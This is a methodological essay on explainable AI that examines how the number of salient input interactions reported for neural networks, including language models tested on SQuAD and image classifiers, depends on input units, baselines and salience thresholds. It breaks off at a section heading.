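# How salience thresholds and input units affect the number of interactions reported for a neural network

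## What is being counted when a few dozen interactions are said to explain an output?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into one or more numbers through far too many steps for a person to follow. Some researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to explain these outputs, hide parts of the input and record how the output changes, without examining the steps in between. They then attribute the change to single parts and to combinations of parts. In this work, an interaction is a set of parts that together change the output by an amount that the smaller sets inside it do not account for.

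An input with ten parts has 1,023 such sets. Yet a research group around Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has reported for several years that only a few dozen of them matter for any one output. In *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2023) found that 10 to 100 were enough for most of the networks they tried. The group takes such counts as a sign that trained networks use a small number of symbolic patterns. But each count depends on several choices a researcher has to make before computing it.

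### Units, masking and the output

An input unit is a part of the input that the researcher keeps or hides as a whole, such as a word, a token (a text fragment that a language model processes), a patch of an image, or a larger region. The number of units is n.

The input units can be coarse. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) studied three-dimensional objects made of 2,500 points each, and used eight to ten meaningful parts, such as the seat or front wheel of a motorbike, as the units. The units also don't have to cover the whole input. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested language models on passages of thirty or more words, but counted only the interactions among ten meaningful words picked from each passage, with all the other words left in place throughout.

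To hide, or mask, a unit, researchers replace it with a fixed baseline value that should carry no information. There is no agreed baseline. Li and Zhang used the average over the dataset for tables and most of their photographs, zero for handwritten digits, and the centre of the object for three-dimensional points. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, the group's latest survey of its results, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) masked a word by replacing its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside a language model, with a baseline embedding. For images, they overwrote blocks of values in an early layer of the network rather than pixels.

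Each unit can be either present or masked, so n units give 2^n versions of the input. Three units give 8 versions, ten give 1,024, and twenty-five give more than 33 million. Zhang and colleagues had cut their images into 25 blocks, but they merged neighbouring blocks into 13 units when they needed the output on every version. The rapid growth in the number of versions is the main reason n stays near ten in most of the experiments.

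The network then processes every version, and the researcher records one number for each. For a classifier, this number is usually the log odds of the correct class, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. Log odds are 0 at a probability of one half, about 2.2 at 0.9 and about 4.6 at 0.99. For a language model, p is the probability of the next token. Below, v(T) is the output when only the units in the set T are visible, v(∅) is the output when everything is masked, and u(T) = v(T) − v(∅) is the change caused by the visible units.

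### The interaction effect

The definition of an interaction comes from game theory. In 1963 the economist John Harsanyi proposed a measure, now called the Harsanyi dividend, of what a coalition of players earns beyond what the smaller coalitions inside it earn. If the input units are the players and the network's output is the payoff, the dividend of a set S of units is its interaction effect, I(S).

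For a single unit, I is the change in output when that unit alone is visible. For a pair {a, b} it is u(a, b) − u(a) − u(b), whatever the two do together that they do not do separately. For larger sets the subtraction would remove some contributions twice, so the signs have to alternate:

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · u(T), summed over all subsets T of S.

The order of an interaction is |S|, the number of units in S. A single unit counts as a first-order interaction, so the reported counts include some effects that involve only one unit.

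Suppose a network outputs the log odds that a text is favourable. The text is "not very good", and each word is a unit. The outputs in the table are invented.

| Words kept | Output v | Change u | Interaction effect I |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2 | 0 | – |
| not | −0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| very | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| good | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| not, very | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| not, good | −1.3 | −1.5 | −3.0 |
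| very, good | 3.1 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| not, very, good | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.6 |

For "not" and "good", the effect is −1.5 − (−0.5) − 2.0 = −3.0. "Good" raises the output by 2.0 on its own but lowers it by 1.0 when "not" is present, and the effect of −3.0 is the difference between the two. For all three words, the effect is the full change, minus the changes for the three pairs, plus the changes for the three single words, which gives −1.2 − (−0.4 − 1.5 + 2.9) + (−0.5 + 0.1 + 2.0) = −0.6.

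The seven effects add up to −0.5 + 0.1 + 2.0 + 0.0 − 3.0 + 0.8 − 0.6 = −1.2, which is exactly the change in output from the fully masked text to the full text. The same sum works for any part of the text. When only "very" and "good" are visible, the effects are 0.1, 2.0 and 0.8, and their sum of 2.9 matches the change in the table.

More familiar methods give each word a single score. The best known, the Shapley value, can be calculated by dividing each interaction effect equally among the words involved. "Good" then receives 2.0 − 1.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.7. This mildly positive score doesn't show that the word strongly raises the output when alone and strongly lowers it after "not". Interactions show these effects separately, but they require 2^n − 1 numbers instead of n. An explanation that long is of little use unless most of the numbers are close to zero.

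### What the matching theorem guarantees

The agreement in the example is no accident of the invented numbers. The universal matching theorem states that for every set S of visible units,

v(S) = v(∅) + the sum of I(T) over all non-empty subsets T of S.

To prove this, we expand each effect on the right into its signed sum of outputs and count how often the output for each subset L of S appears. If L lacks m of the units in S, its output appears once for every set that contains L and is contained in S, which makes 2^m times. When m is above zero, half of these have a plus sign and half a minus sign, so they cancel, leaving only the output for S itself. Ren, Gao and colleagues add that no other assignment of effects to sets of units has this property.

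The argument holds for any table of 2^n numbers, whether or not they come from a neural network. If the output column above were filled with dice rolls, the seven effects would still reproduce every entry. The effects are the same information as the outputs in different coordinates, much as a list of daily temperatures can be stored as a starting value and a list of changes.

This makes some of the evidence for interactions weaker than it looks. Ren, Li and colleagues measured how closely several explanation methods reproduce a network's outputs on masked inputs. For one five-layer network, trained to spot commercials in television news, the mean squared error was 125.5 for Shapley values and 9.4 × 10⁻¹² for interaction effects. The second figure is only rounding error, because an explanation with as many adjustable numbers as there are outputs to match will always match them, whatever the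 network has learned.

Li and Zhang raised this difficulty themselves, warning that the effect might be "just a mathematical transformation" that guarantees the sum. They set out to check whether the strong effects are few, recur across inputs and networks, and push consistently towards one class. Ren, Li and colleagues likewise state the exact match as a theorem and the small number of strong effects as a remark based on observation. Summaries can easily lose this distinction. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026), for instance, argues that interactions are faithful because very sparse ones match a language model's outputs on "exponentially many samples". With ten units, those samples are 1,024 masked versions of one prompt, and the theorem guarantees the match only if all the effects are kept. It is an empirical finding that a few of them do nearly as well, and the theorem does not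 guarantee it.

Some functions spread their strength over many interactions. Ren, Gao and colleagues discuss an output that is +1 when the number of visible units is odd and −1 when it is even. The formula then gives every set an effect of size 2^|S|. With ten units, all 1,023 effects are nonzero, ranging in size from 2 for a single unit to 1,024 for all ten. A sine wave over the sum of the units and random noise also spread their strength widely, and the theorem holds in all these cases.

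So any proof of sparsity has to assume something about the network. Ren, Gao and colleagues assume that interactions above a certain order vanish, that the output rises on average as more units become visible, and that it does not fall too quickly as units are hidden. The second assumption held for between 84.5 and 89.9 percent of the sentences they tried, depending on the language model. From these conditions they derive a limit on the combined effect of all interactions of a given order. If positive and negative effects do not largely cancel, this also limits their total strength. When the total strength is A, at most A/τ interactions can reach a threshold τ. The bound therefore depends on the choice of τ, and halving τ doubles it.

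### Strong effects and weak ones

The distribution of strength across the effects could support the claim of sparsity. Researchers ignore the signs of the effects and sort them from strongest to weakest to get the strength curve. For "not very good", the values are 3.0, 2.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.0. In the published plots, the curve usually starts high, drops steeply and then stays close to zero for hundreds of sets.

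An interaction is salient if its absolute effect exceeds a chosen threshold, and the interaction count is the number of salient interactions on one input, usually averaged over many inputs. Li and Zhang mostly use a relative threshold of 0.05 times the strongest effect on the same input, as do Ren, Gao and colleagues. In the example this threshold is 0.15, and five of the seven effects exceed it. That is not a sparse result, but a three-word input leaves little room for sparsity. Zhang and colleagues instead set the threshold at 2 percent of the average change in output between fully masked and complete inputs. If that average were 1.2, which is the change for the example sentence, the threshold would be 0.024 and "very" on its own would also be salient, raising the count to six.

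A low count does not by itself show that a few interactions explain the output, because weak effects can add up. Suppose 30 of 1,023 effects are salient and the other 993 all lie just under a relative threshold of 0.05. If those 993 had the same sign, together they would move the output nearly fifty times as much as the strongest interaction. Judging by the published plots, real strengths fall off much faster than this, but the possibility is why a count needs to be accompanied by the fidelity, which measures how closely the retained interactions reproduce the network's outputs on the masked inputs.

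### Interactions that need only one unit

The effect defined so far behaves like a logical AND because it appears only when every unit in the set is visible. Networks also respond to patterns that any one of several units is enough to reveal. Ren, Gao and colleagues give the example of a sky that a network could recognise from any single blue patch. The AND formula needs many effects to describe a simple rule of this kind. If the output rises by 1 when at least one of three patches is visible, each single patch gets an effect of +1, each pair −1 and the triple +1, which makes seven effects of equal strength. With ten patches, there are 1,023.

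An OR interaction is an effect that appears when at least one unit of a set is present. Its formula is the AND formula with visible and masked units exchanged:

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · u(N∖T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where N∖T stands for all units except those in T. Applied to the three patches it gives a single effect of 1, for the full set, and zero for all the others. (For a single unit there is no difference between AND and OR.)

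*Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs* (2023) proposed treating the output as a mixture of the two types, and much of the group's later work does so. The effects still match the outputs exactly. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) shows that the output on a masked input equals v(∅) plus every AND effect whose units are all visible and every OR effect with at least one visible unit. But the set of effects is no longer unique. Ten units now give 2,046 possible effects to fit only 1,024 outputs, so many different sets of effects fit equally well. The group chooses one by an optimisation that favours sparse solutions. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) concedes that the ambiguity brings "considerable uncertainty" into the result.

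### The claim, and the choices behind a count

In the newest version of the claim, Zhang and colleagues say that when an input is divided into about ten units, a small number of salient interactions closely reproduce a trained network's outputs on all masked versions of the input. The average number is between 10.2 and 79.1, depending on the network, out of roughly two thousand possible interactions.

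The number of interactions said to explain an output depends on six choices. One is how the input is divided into units, which determines what can interact and how many interactions are possible. Another is the masking value, or baseline. Ren, Li and colleagues state that sparsity depends on the baseline values as well as on the network. They adjusted the baselines within a narrow range around the data average to make the effects sparser, and usually obtained fewer strong patterns without changing the network.

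Whether two words interact can also depend on the output scale. Suppose the probability of the correct class is 0.5 with everything masked, and each of two words triples the odds. In log odds, each word adds 1.10 and both together add 2.20, so the interaction is zero. In probabilities, each word alone adds 0.25, but both together raise the probability to 0.9, adding only 0.40, so the interaction is −0.10.

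Researchers also choose whether to count AND interactions alone or both AND and OR interactions, and whether to remove noise, meaning small fluctuations in the outputs, before they compute any effects. Finally, they choose the threshold, which determined whether "very" counted as an interaction in the example above.

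## Which settings produced the published counts?

The Shanghai group's papers report about 10 to 150 interactions per input. The papers differ in their networks, input units, thresholds and types of interaction, so two equal counts may describe quite different results.

Two of the papers use interactions to study something else and report a count incidentally. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tracks the interactions in language models during supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the desired answers. *How Does Parameter Pruning Reshape DNN Representations?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines which interactions disappear when parameters or whole blocks are removed from trained networks.

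In the table, a threshold of 0.05 means 5 percent of the strongest interaction on the same input. The figure after ± is the standard deviation across inputs. The number of possible interactions leaves out the empty set, and it doubles when a study counts both AND and OR interactions. A dash means no figure accompanies the count.

| Study, model and data | Input unit | n | Possible interactions | Threshold | Filters and selection | Count and spread |
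|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Zhang: classifiers for tables, images and 3D objects | annotated part (3D objects) | 8–10 (3D objects) | 255–1,023 | 0.05 | – | about 20–80 for all networks together |
| Ren, Gao and colleagues: OPT-1.3B, SQuAD | word | 10 | 1,023 | 0.05 | ten chosen words per passage | 28.7 ± 52.4 |
| The same: LLaMA-7B, SQuAD | word | 10 | 1,023 | 0.05 | as above | 50.5 ± 40.4 |
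| The same: Aquila-7B, SQuAD | word | 10 | 1,023 | 0.05 | as above | 30.1 ± 26.2 |
| The same: five-layer network, television news | table column | 10 | 1,023 | 0.1 | – | 54.4 ± 36.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues: four image classifiers, 1,000 ImageNet images | block of an early layer | 10 | 2,046 | 2% of the average output change | the 10 most active of 25 blocks | average within 10.2–79.1 |
| The same: about ten language models, 100 sentences | word or phrase | 10 | 2,046 | as above | phrases chosen by hand | average within 10.2–79.1 |
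| The same: PointNet, 100 motorbikes | annotated part | 9 | 1,022 | as above | – | average within 10.2–79.1 |
| Li and colleagues: image classifiers and language models, 100 inputs | patch or word | 10 | 2,046 | – | most influential patches; random words, no stop words | at most about 50 on average |
| Zhang, Cheng and colleagues: language models, 20 inputs | word | – | – | – | sampled words | 50–150, quoted from earlier work |

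### Small classifiers in 2023

Li and Zhang's range of 20 to 80 covers networks trained on different tasks. Some classified tic-tac-toe positions or Wi-Fi signal strengths, others classified handwritten digits or faces with and without glasses, and two classified three-dimensional objects. A motorbike had nine annotated parts. Li and Zhang give a single range for them all, so the count of 80 need not come from an object with only eight parts.

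The published range comes from strength curves, each averaged over many inputs. A count read off an averaged curve can differ from the average count. Suppose one input has 10 interactions of strength 1, another has 90, and all other effects are zero. The mean count is 50, but positions 11 to 90 on the averaged curve have strength 0.5, so the curve gives a count of 90 at a threshold of 0.05. If the extra 80 interactions had strength 0.06 instead, their average would be 0.03 and the curve would give a count of 10, although the mean count would still be 50.

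Another experiment by Li and Zhang offers a rough check on the range. They trained two networks for the same task and measured what share of the first network's salient interactions were also salient in the second. The overlap was between 50 and 95 percent, and it grew as they raised the first network's threshold from 0.05 to 0.3. Random sets of interactions of the same sizes usually overlapped by less than 5 percent.

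The probability that a randomly drawn interaction is among the second network's salient interactions equals their share of all possible interactions. In most of these tests, that share must have been less than 5 percent. This limit is 51 interactions for ten units but only 12 for eight, which is below the reported minimum of 20. The networks in this test therefore probably had more than eight units, and a count of 80 among eight units looks unlikely.

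### Language models on SQuAD

Ren, Gao and colleagues give the most detailed figures. They ran three language models with 1.3 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 sentences from SQuAD, a dataset for testing reading comprehension, and counted only AND interactions. They found averages of 29, 51 and 30, which are the basis for the claim that a few dozen interactions explain a language model's output.

The standard deviations are large. For OPT-1.3B, the mean is 29 and the standard deviation is 52. A count can't fall below 1, because the strongest interaction always exceeds 5 percent of itself, so the high values must lie far above the mean. For example, if 95 percent of the sentences had 17 salient interactions and the other 5 percent had 257, the mean would be 29 and the standard deviation 52. The real distribution is surely less tidy, but it must be similarly skewed. Most sentences probably have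 fewer interactions than the mean, while a few have so many that the interactions can hardly be called sparse.

The average also depends on which sentences go into it. Ren, Gao and colleagues report separate counts for the sentences that violate the monotonicity assumption of their proof (an output that rises on average as more words become visible), and these are higher for every model:

| Model | Sentences that meet the assumption | Sentences that violate it | Average over both (calculated) |
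|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 29.1 ± 52.5 | 42.7 ± 38.9 | 30.4 |
| LLaMA-7B | 50.7 ± 40.4 | 79.7 ± 59.4 | 55.2 |
| Aquila-7B | 30.2 ± 26.2 | 65.9 ± 70.0 | 34.6 |

The last column weights the two groups by their share of the sentences. The headline averages of 28.7, 50.5 and 30.1 are lower than these weighted averages and almost equal to the averages for the sentences that meet the assumption, so they probably cover only those sentences. The upper bound that Ren, Gao and colleagues present alongside them is also proved only for such sentences. Including the others would raise the averages by only two to five interactions. But the sentences the theory doesn't cover are less sparse, and in Aquila-7B they have more than twice as many interactions as the rest.

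The sample size is also unclear, though this is a smaller problem. The paper reports that 89.87 percent of the sentences met the assumption for OPT-1.3B, which is impossible with exactly 1,000 sentences because it would mean 898.7 of them. The final samples must have been a different size, and any rule for leaving out sentences could have affected the averages.

The upper bound averages 198 salient interactions per sentence for OPT-1.3B, 293 for LLaMA-7B and 184 for Aquila-7B. These averages are about six or seven times the actual counts and between 18 and 29 percent of all possible interactions. A network with 150 salient interactions per sentence would also satisfy the theory, so the evidence for a few dozen comes from the measurements.

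The same paper reports 54.4 interactions for a small network trained on a table of television news features, but at a threshold of 0.1. Lowering the threshold can only add interactions, so the count at 0.05 would be at least 54.4, which is higher than for any of the three language models. The increase would equal the number of effects between 5 and 10 percent as strong as the strongest.

### The counts of 2026

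Zhang and colleagues published the group's broadest set of counts in August 2026. They tested four image classifiers, the PointNet network for three-dimensional objects, and about ten language models with 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters.

The paper reports a range of 10.2 to 79.1 without giving a threshold, but it presumably used the cut-off in its methods, 2 percent of the average change in output. The same value is the largest error allowed when fitting the interactions to the outputs. This threshold is the same for all inputs to a model, so an input that barely changes the output may have no salient interactions, whereas a relative threshold always leaves at least one.

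Zhang and colleagues conclude that sparsity stays fairly stable as models get larger. But the highest average is nearly eight times the lowest, which is hard to call stable unless most of the difference is between types of network. Such a difference would not be surprising, because image blocks, phrases and motorbike parts are very different units.

These are also averages that leave out the variation between inputs. If the counts for a language model vary as much as they did for LLaMA-7B in the earlier study, with a standard deviation of about 40, an average over 100 sentences has a standard error of about 4. This is small enough to distinguish an average of 10 from one of 79. But the average is a poor guide to the most complicated sentences, which may have several times as many interactions.

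To test whether a short list of interactions is enough, Zhang and colleagues used the 100 strongest interactions on each input to predict the outputs on all masked versions of it. The predictions accounted for 99.7 percent of the variance in the outputs. But 100 is more than the average number of salient interactions for any of the models, and the predictions also included a constant for each input that made up for part of what the omitted interactions contributed. The fit could be worse with only the salient interactions, particularly for a model that has about ten of them.

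Li and colleagues followed in September with a count for networks before pruning. They pooled the interactions from 100 inputs, sorted them by strength, and reported that the set was typically no larger than 5,000, or an average of 50 per input. Their appendix on sparsity gives no threshold for this figure. The average also doesn't show how much the count varies between inputs. If ten inputs had 300 interactions each and the other ninety had 22 each, the average would still be about 50.

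For images, the researchers divided an early layer of the network into 49 or 64 patches and kept the ten with the highest scores from Integrated Gradients, a method that estimates how much each part of an input influences the output. For language models, they drew ten words at random from each sentence, leaving out stop words such as "the" and "of". They give the same limit of 50 for both, although only the image units were selected for their estimated influence.

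The fine-tuning study of May 2026 is less useful as a measurement. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues extracted interactions from 20 inputs for each of four combinations of model and dataset. They pooled the effects, plotted them from strongest to weakest, and described the result as sparse because most of the effects lie close to zero. Their algorithm selects interactions above a threshold τ but does not specify its value. Following earlier work, they analyse only the first token of the response. They keep the number of words small because they think fewer than ten text segments are often enough.

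Computing time only partly explains the small samples. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues put it at 30 to 50 seconds per input, so a thousand inputs would take between 8 and 14 hours for one model. With 20 inputs and a standard deviation of 40, the standard error of an average count would be about 9.

The fine-tuning and pruning studies both state that a network typically has 50 to 150 interactions per input, citing Ren, Gao and colleagues. The averages in that work run from 29 to 54. Only LLaMA-7B and the television news network average at least 50, and even the sentences that violate the assumption average no more than 80. The quoted range also seems inconsistent with the pruning study's appendix, where 50 is the upper limit. The range may come from other experiments, but the cited averages don't support it.

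### Counts across many inputs

Some published counts describe a whole class of inputs. In 2023, Li and Zhang collected the interactions that were most often salient among inputs of one class into what they called a dictionary. For this test they raised the threshold to 0.1. A dictionary of 30 to 100 interactions usually covered more than 60 to 80 percent of the salient interactions on each input.

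Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with nine units and both AND and OR interactions. A dictionary of 100 interactions covered 83.0 percent of the salient interactions in photographs of people with glasses and 68.7 percent in photographs of motorbikes. The test used only 50 photographs, and the researchers apparently built the dictionary from the same ones, which somewhat raises its coverage. If each of 50 photographs had 40 salient interactions drawn at random from the 1,022 possible ones, the 100 most frequent would still cover roughly a quarter of them. The reported 83 percent is far higher, so the same interactions do recur across photographs.

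However, the number of interactions in a single photograph can differ from the dictionary's 100, because the photograph may contain only some of those interactions, along with others that are missing from the dictionary. The dictionary also covers only 68.7 percent, so it does not contain all the patterns the network uses for motorbikes. The full list could be much longer, because the remaining 31.3 percent may differ from one motorbike to the next.

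### Counts as shares of the possible interactions

The share of possible interactions that a count represents depends on n. Eight units have 255 possible interactions, so 80 salient ones make up 31 percent. With ten units, 80 of 1,023 is only 8 percent, the same share as 20 among eight units. Li and Zhang's range could therefore represent anything from 2 percent (20 interactions among ten units) to 31 percent, although their comparison with random sets makes the upper end doubtful.

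Among the language models that Ren, Gao and colleagues studied, the share is 3 percent for OPT-1.3B and Aquila-7B and 5 percent for LLaMA-7B. On sentences that violate the assumption, it rises to 4 percent for OPT-1.3B, 6 percent for Aquila-7B and 8 percent for LLaMA-7B. The neural network for television news data has a share of 5 percent at its higher threshold.

The newer counts look sparser still, partly because including OR interactions doubles the number of possible effects from 1,023 to 2,046 without adding any outputs to explain. The counts of 10.2 and 79.1 are 0.5 and 3.9 percent of 2,046, but 1.0 and 7.7 percent of 1,023, which is close to the older shares. The pruning study's limit of 50 is 2.4 percent of 2,046 or 4.9 percent of 1,023.

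A share can also fall because a researcher adds input units that have no influence. If a word never affects the output, whichever other words are visible, every interaction that contains it is zero. This is because the formula for the effect pairs each set without the word with a set that includes it, and the two have the same output and opposite signs, so they cancel. If a network has 30 salient interactions among eight words, the share is 12 percent. Adding two words without influence lowers the share to 3 percent, but the count stays at 30, so the explanation is no shorter.

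The count avoids this problem, but it has a limit that depends on n, and it includes single units. A network that added a fixed contribution from each of ten words could have a count of ten without combining any of them. The lowest average in the 2026 study is 10.2. That model may combine its inputs in a few simple ways or hardly at all, depending on how many of its salient interactions contain more than one unit. Neither the count nor the share gives that number, so a published count would be easier to interpret with a breakdown by order.

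### Which counts can be compared

The three SQuAD averages are the easiest to compare because they share the same dataset, number of words, threshold and type of interaction. If each average covers around 900 sentences, the difference between 51 for LLaMA-7B and 29 for OPT-1.3B is about ten times its standard error, while the difference between OPT-1.3B and Aquila-7B is smaller than its standard error. However, the relative threshold depends on the strongest interaction, which may be larger in one model than in another.

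It is also reasonable to compare sentences that meet the monotonicity assumption with sentences that violate it, because the model and the settings stay the same. But the comparison doesn't show that the violation causes the extra interactions, since sentences that are difficult for the model may lead to both.

The count for the television news network is only a lower limit in this comparison because its threshold was higher. Li and Zhang's 20 to 80 interactions are less comparable. Their threshold was the same as for the language models, but they mixed several kinds of input units, and n was not always ten.

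Little can be concluded from the similarity between the 50.5 interactions in LLaMA-7B and the limit of 50 in the pruning study, which used the same model. There, the researchers used different sentences, drew the words at random, added OR interactions and removed small fluctuations from the outputs. Some of these changes may raise the count while others lower it, so the similarity could be a coincidence. Words outside the chosen ten can also affect the count, because they may alter the interactions among those ten.

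The two most recent studies, Zhang et al. and Li et al., are a better match. Both used 100 sentences on the same list of topics, from corporate restructuring to climate, and their sets of models overlap. Both counted AND and OR interactions and allowed for deviations of about 2 percent of an output change. The main known difference is that one team chose phrases by hand and the other drew words at random. A limit of 50 is well within the range of 10.2 to 79.1. Of the studies here, these two come closest to a repeated measurement, but the same group carried out both, and the match is uncertain because the threshold is missing from the pruning study.

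The differences between the older and newer counts do not show that newer language models use fewer interactions, because the settings changed along with the models. In the pruning study, Li and colleagues ran LLaMA-7B and the newer LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B under the same settings, but they report only a common limit of about 50, without the separate counts that would allow a direct comparison.

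## How much does the count change with the salience threshold?

Li and Zhang's 20 to 80 interactions and the SQuAD averages of 29 to 51 all depend on a threshold of 0.05. A lower threshold would add only a few interactions if the strength curve falls steeply around 0.05, but possibly hundreds if it falls slowly.

### Three invented strength curves

Each curve shows effects from strongest to weakest, as fractions of the strongest one. On the first curve, the k-th strongest effect is exp(−(k − 1)/10), so each effect is about 10 percent weaker than the one before. On the second, it is 1/k, so the second effect is half as strong as the first and the tenth is a tenth as strong. The third curve follows the first for 20 effects and then drops to zero, which leaves a gap between the weakest nonzero effect, at 0.15, and the zeros.

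| Threshold | Exponential curve | 1/k curve | Curve with a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 13 | 3 | 13 |
| 0.1 | 24 | 9 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 30 | 19 | 20 |
| 0.02 | 40 | 49 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 47 | 99 | 20 |

On the exponential curve, an effect exceeds a threshold τ when k − 1 is less than 10 ln(1/τ), so halving the threshold adds about seven interactions, whatever its starting value. On the 1/k curve, halving the threshold roughly doubles the count. On the curve with a gap, every threshold below 0.15 gives 20 interactions.

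Changing the threshold can also reverse which of two networks appears sparser. At a threshold of 0.05, the 1/k curve has 19 interactions and the exponential curve has 30, but at thresholds below about 0.027 the 1/k curve has more. The 19 interactions also leave out far more of the network's behaviour than the 30 do. If each curve has 1,023 effects in total, those below 0.05 hold 53 percent of the total strength on the 1/k curve and only 5 percent on the exponential curve.

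The count at one threshold is not enough to determine how interaction strength falls with rank. Suppose an input has 50 salient interactions at a threshold of 0.05, about the average for LLaMA-7B. If strength falls exponentially with rank k, the input has about 39 salient interactions at 0.1 and 76 at 0.01. If strength falls as a power of k, somewhat more slowly than 1/k, the input has about 20 at 0.1 and 409 at 0.01. Few people would call 409 sparse, since it is 40 percent of all possible interactions among ten units.

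The same uncertainty affects the television news network, which averages 54.4 interactions at a threshold of 0.1. An input with that many would have about 70 at a threshold of 0.05 if the strengths fell exponentially, but about 180 if they fell as a power of k.

### Are the weak effects really zero?

Ren, Gao and colleagues defend their threshold by arguing that few interaction effects fall between zero and the threshold. An interaction effect is a sum of 2^|S| outputs with alternating signs. They argue that if the network has no AND relationship among exactly the units in S, these terms cancel and the effect is exactly zero. If it does have one, they argue, the effect is large enough to pass the threshold. A tiny nonzero effect would require many terms to almost cancel, which is very unlikely, although they allow that a few such effects may exist. The argument also assumes that the outputs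 contain no random noise.

If the argument is right, moving the threshold within the gap doesn't change the count. But the argument doesn't establish where the gap begins, or why a real AND relationship should have at least 5 percent of the strength of the strongest one rather than 1 percent.

The argument based on a large number of terms is also weak for small sets. The effect of a single unit is the difference between two outputs, and the effect of a pair involves only four outputs. A word that matters slightly will have a small effect without any coincidence. In the example "not very good", the effect of "very" was 0.1, compared with 3.0 for the strongest interaction.

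Many weak effects can also have one simple cause. Suppose each of ten visible words adds 1 to a sum s, and the network's output is s + 0.01s². Each single word then has an effect of 1.01, each of the 45 pairs has an effect of 0.02, and all larger sets have none. The pair effects all come from the small squared term. At a threshold of 0.05 the count is 10, and at 0.01 it is 55. The 45 pairs together contribute 0.9 to the full output of 11, nearly as much as a single word. A small cubic term would add weak effects for all 120 triples.

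In the same work, Ren, Gao and colleagues expand the network's output as a Taylor series, a sum of products of powers of the inputs. They show that I(S) is the sum of all the terms that involve every unit in S and no other units. In a smooth function, these terms often become small as the sets get larger, but there is no general reason for them to vanish, so we would normally expect small nonzero effects.

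They report that in the measured curves, most interactions below the threshold had "roughly exponentially decreasing strength". This is also hard to reconcile with a gap, because an exponential decline is smooth, and the effects just below the threshold are almost as strong as those just above it.

Both statements could still be true, because the curves they describe are averages over many inputs. Suppose each input has some number of effects of strength 1 and all its other effects are zero. The height of the averaged curve at position k is then the share of inputs with at least k strong effects. If this share falls by a tenth with each position, the averaged curve is exponential even though no input has any effects between 0 and 1. A curve for one input avoids this problem, but it should have a logarithmic strength axis, because effects of 0.01 and 0.001 both look like zero on a linear axis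 that runs up to 1.

I think a steep exponential decline in interaction strength would be a better defence of the threshold than the argument about cancellation, because it would allow for weak effects and still keep the count fairly stable. But an exponential decline can also be gradual, which would make the count less stable. If strengths halve every seven positions in the ranking, halving the threshold adds seven interactions, and if they halve every 70 positions, it adds 70.

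### Results at more than one threshold

Ren, Gao and colleagues, Li and Zhang, and Zhang and colleagues each give the count per input at only one threshold for each network. However, Li and Zhang repeated two other measurements at different thresholds, and these give some indirect evidence about the strength curve.

Halving the salience threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 enlarged the dictionary of interactions for a class of inputs by a third to a half. Reaching the same coverage took 30 to 100 interactions at 0.1 and 40 to 150 at 0.05. The dictionary grew because some interactions had effects between 0.05 and 0.1, so they counted as salient only at the lower threshold.

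The growth is closer to that of an exponential curve than a 1/k curve. For the same change in threshold, the count rises by about 30 percent on an exponential curve and doubles on a 1/k curve. But a dictionary can grow faster than the count per input, because weak interactions may differ more from one input to the next. The ranges are also rough and cover several networks, so the growth is only weak evidence for the exponential shape, though it is better evidence against a gap.

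The other measurement is the overlap, the share of one network's salient interactions that are also salient in a second network. Li and Zhang give detailed figures for pairs of VGG-13 and VGG-16 networks, which are image classifiers of different depth. They trained these networks to recognise the handwritten digit three. They varied the first network's threshold and kept the second network's at 0.05.

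| Threshold for the first network | Overlap, VGG-13 pair | Overlap, VGG-16 pair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

These figures also allow a rough estimate of how many interactions lie just above the usual threshold of 0.05. Every interaction that the two networks share at 0.1 is also shared at 0.05, so for the VGG-13 pair, 77 percent of the count at 0.1 cannot exceed 61 percent of the count at 0.05. The count at 0.1 is therefore at most 79 percent of the count at 0.05, so at least a fifth of the first network's salient interactions have between 5 and 10 percent of the strength of the strongest. The VGG-16 figures give the same result. Raising the threshold to 0.3 removes at least 36 percent of the salient interactions in the VGG-13 network and at least 42 percent in the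 VGG-16 network. These estimates treat the images as alike, because the published overlaps are averages.

For these networks, then, the strength curve has no gap immediately above 0.05. The test doesn't extend below 0.05, so the curve could drop to zero just below that. But this would be a strange coincidence, because 0.05 is a round number that the researchers chose for many different networks.

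Li and Zhang interpret the rising overlap as a sign that networks learn strong interactions more reliably than weak ones. This may well be true, but some of the rise comes from how they set the thresholds. An interaction with a relative strength of 0.06 in the first network drops out of the overlap if its strength in the second is 0.04, while one with a strength of 0.30 drops out only if it is less than a sixth as strong in the second network. The overlap would therefore rise with the first threshold even if the differences between the networks were proportionally the same for weak and strong interactions.

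The near misses also mean 0.61 probably understates how similar the two VGG-13 networks are. A better test would compare the strengths of the same interactions in both networks, or at least raise both thresholds together. Networks trained to resist deliberately misleading inputs had somewhat higher overlaps, from 0.66 to 0.98 for VGG-13, but the test had the same design.

### Why the proven limit doubles when the threshold halves

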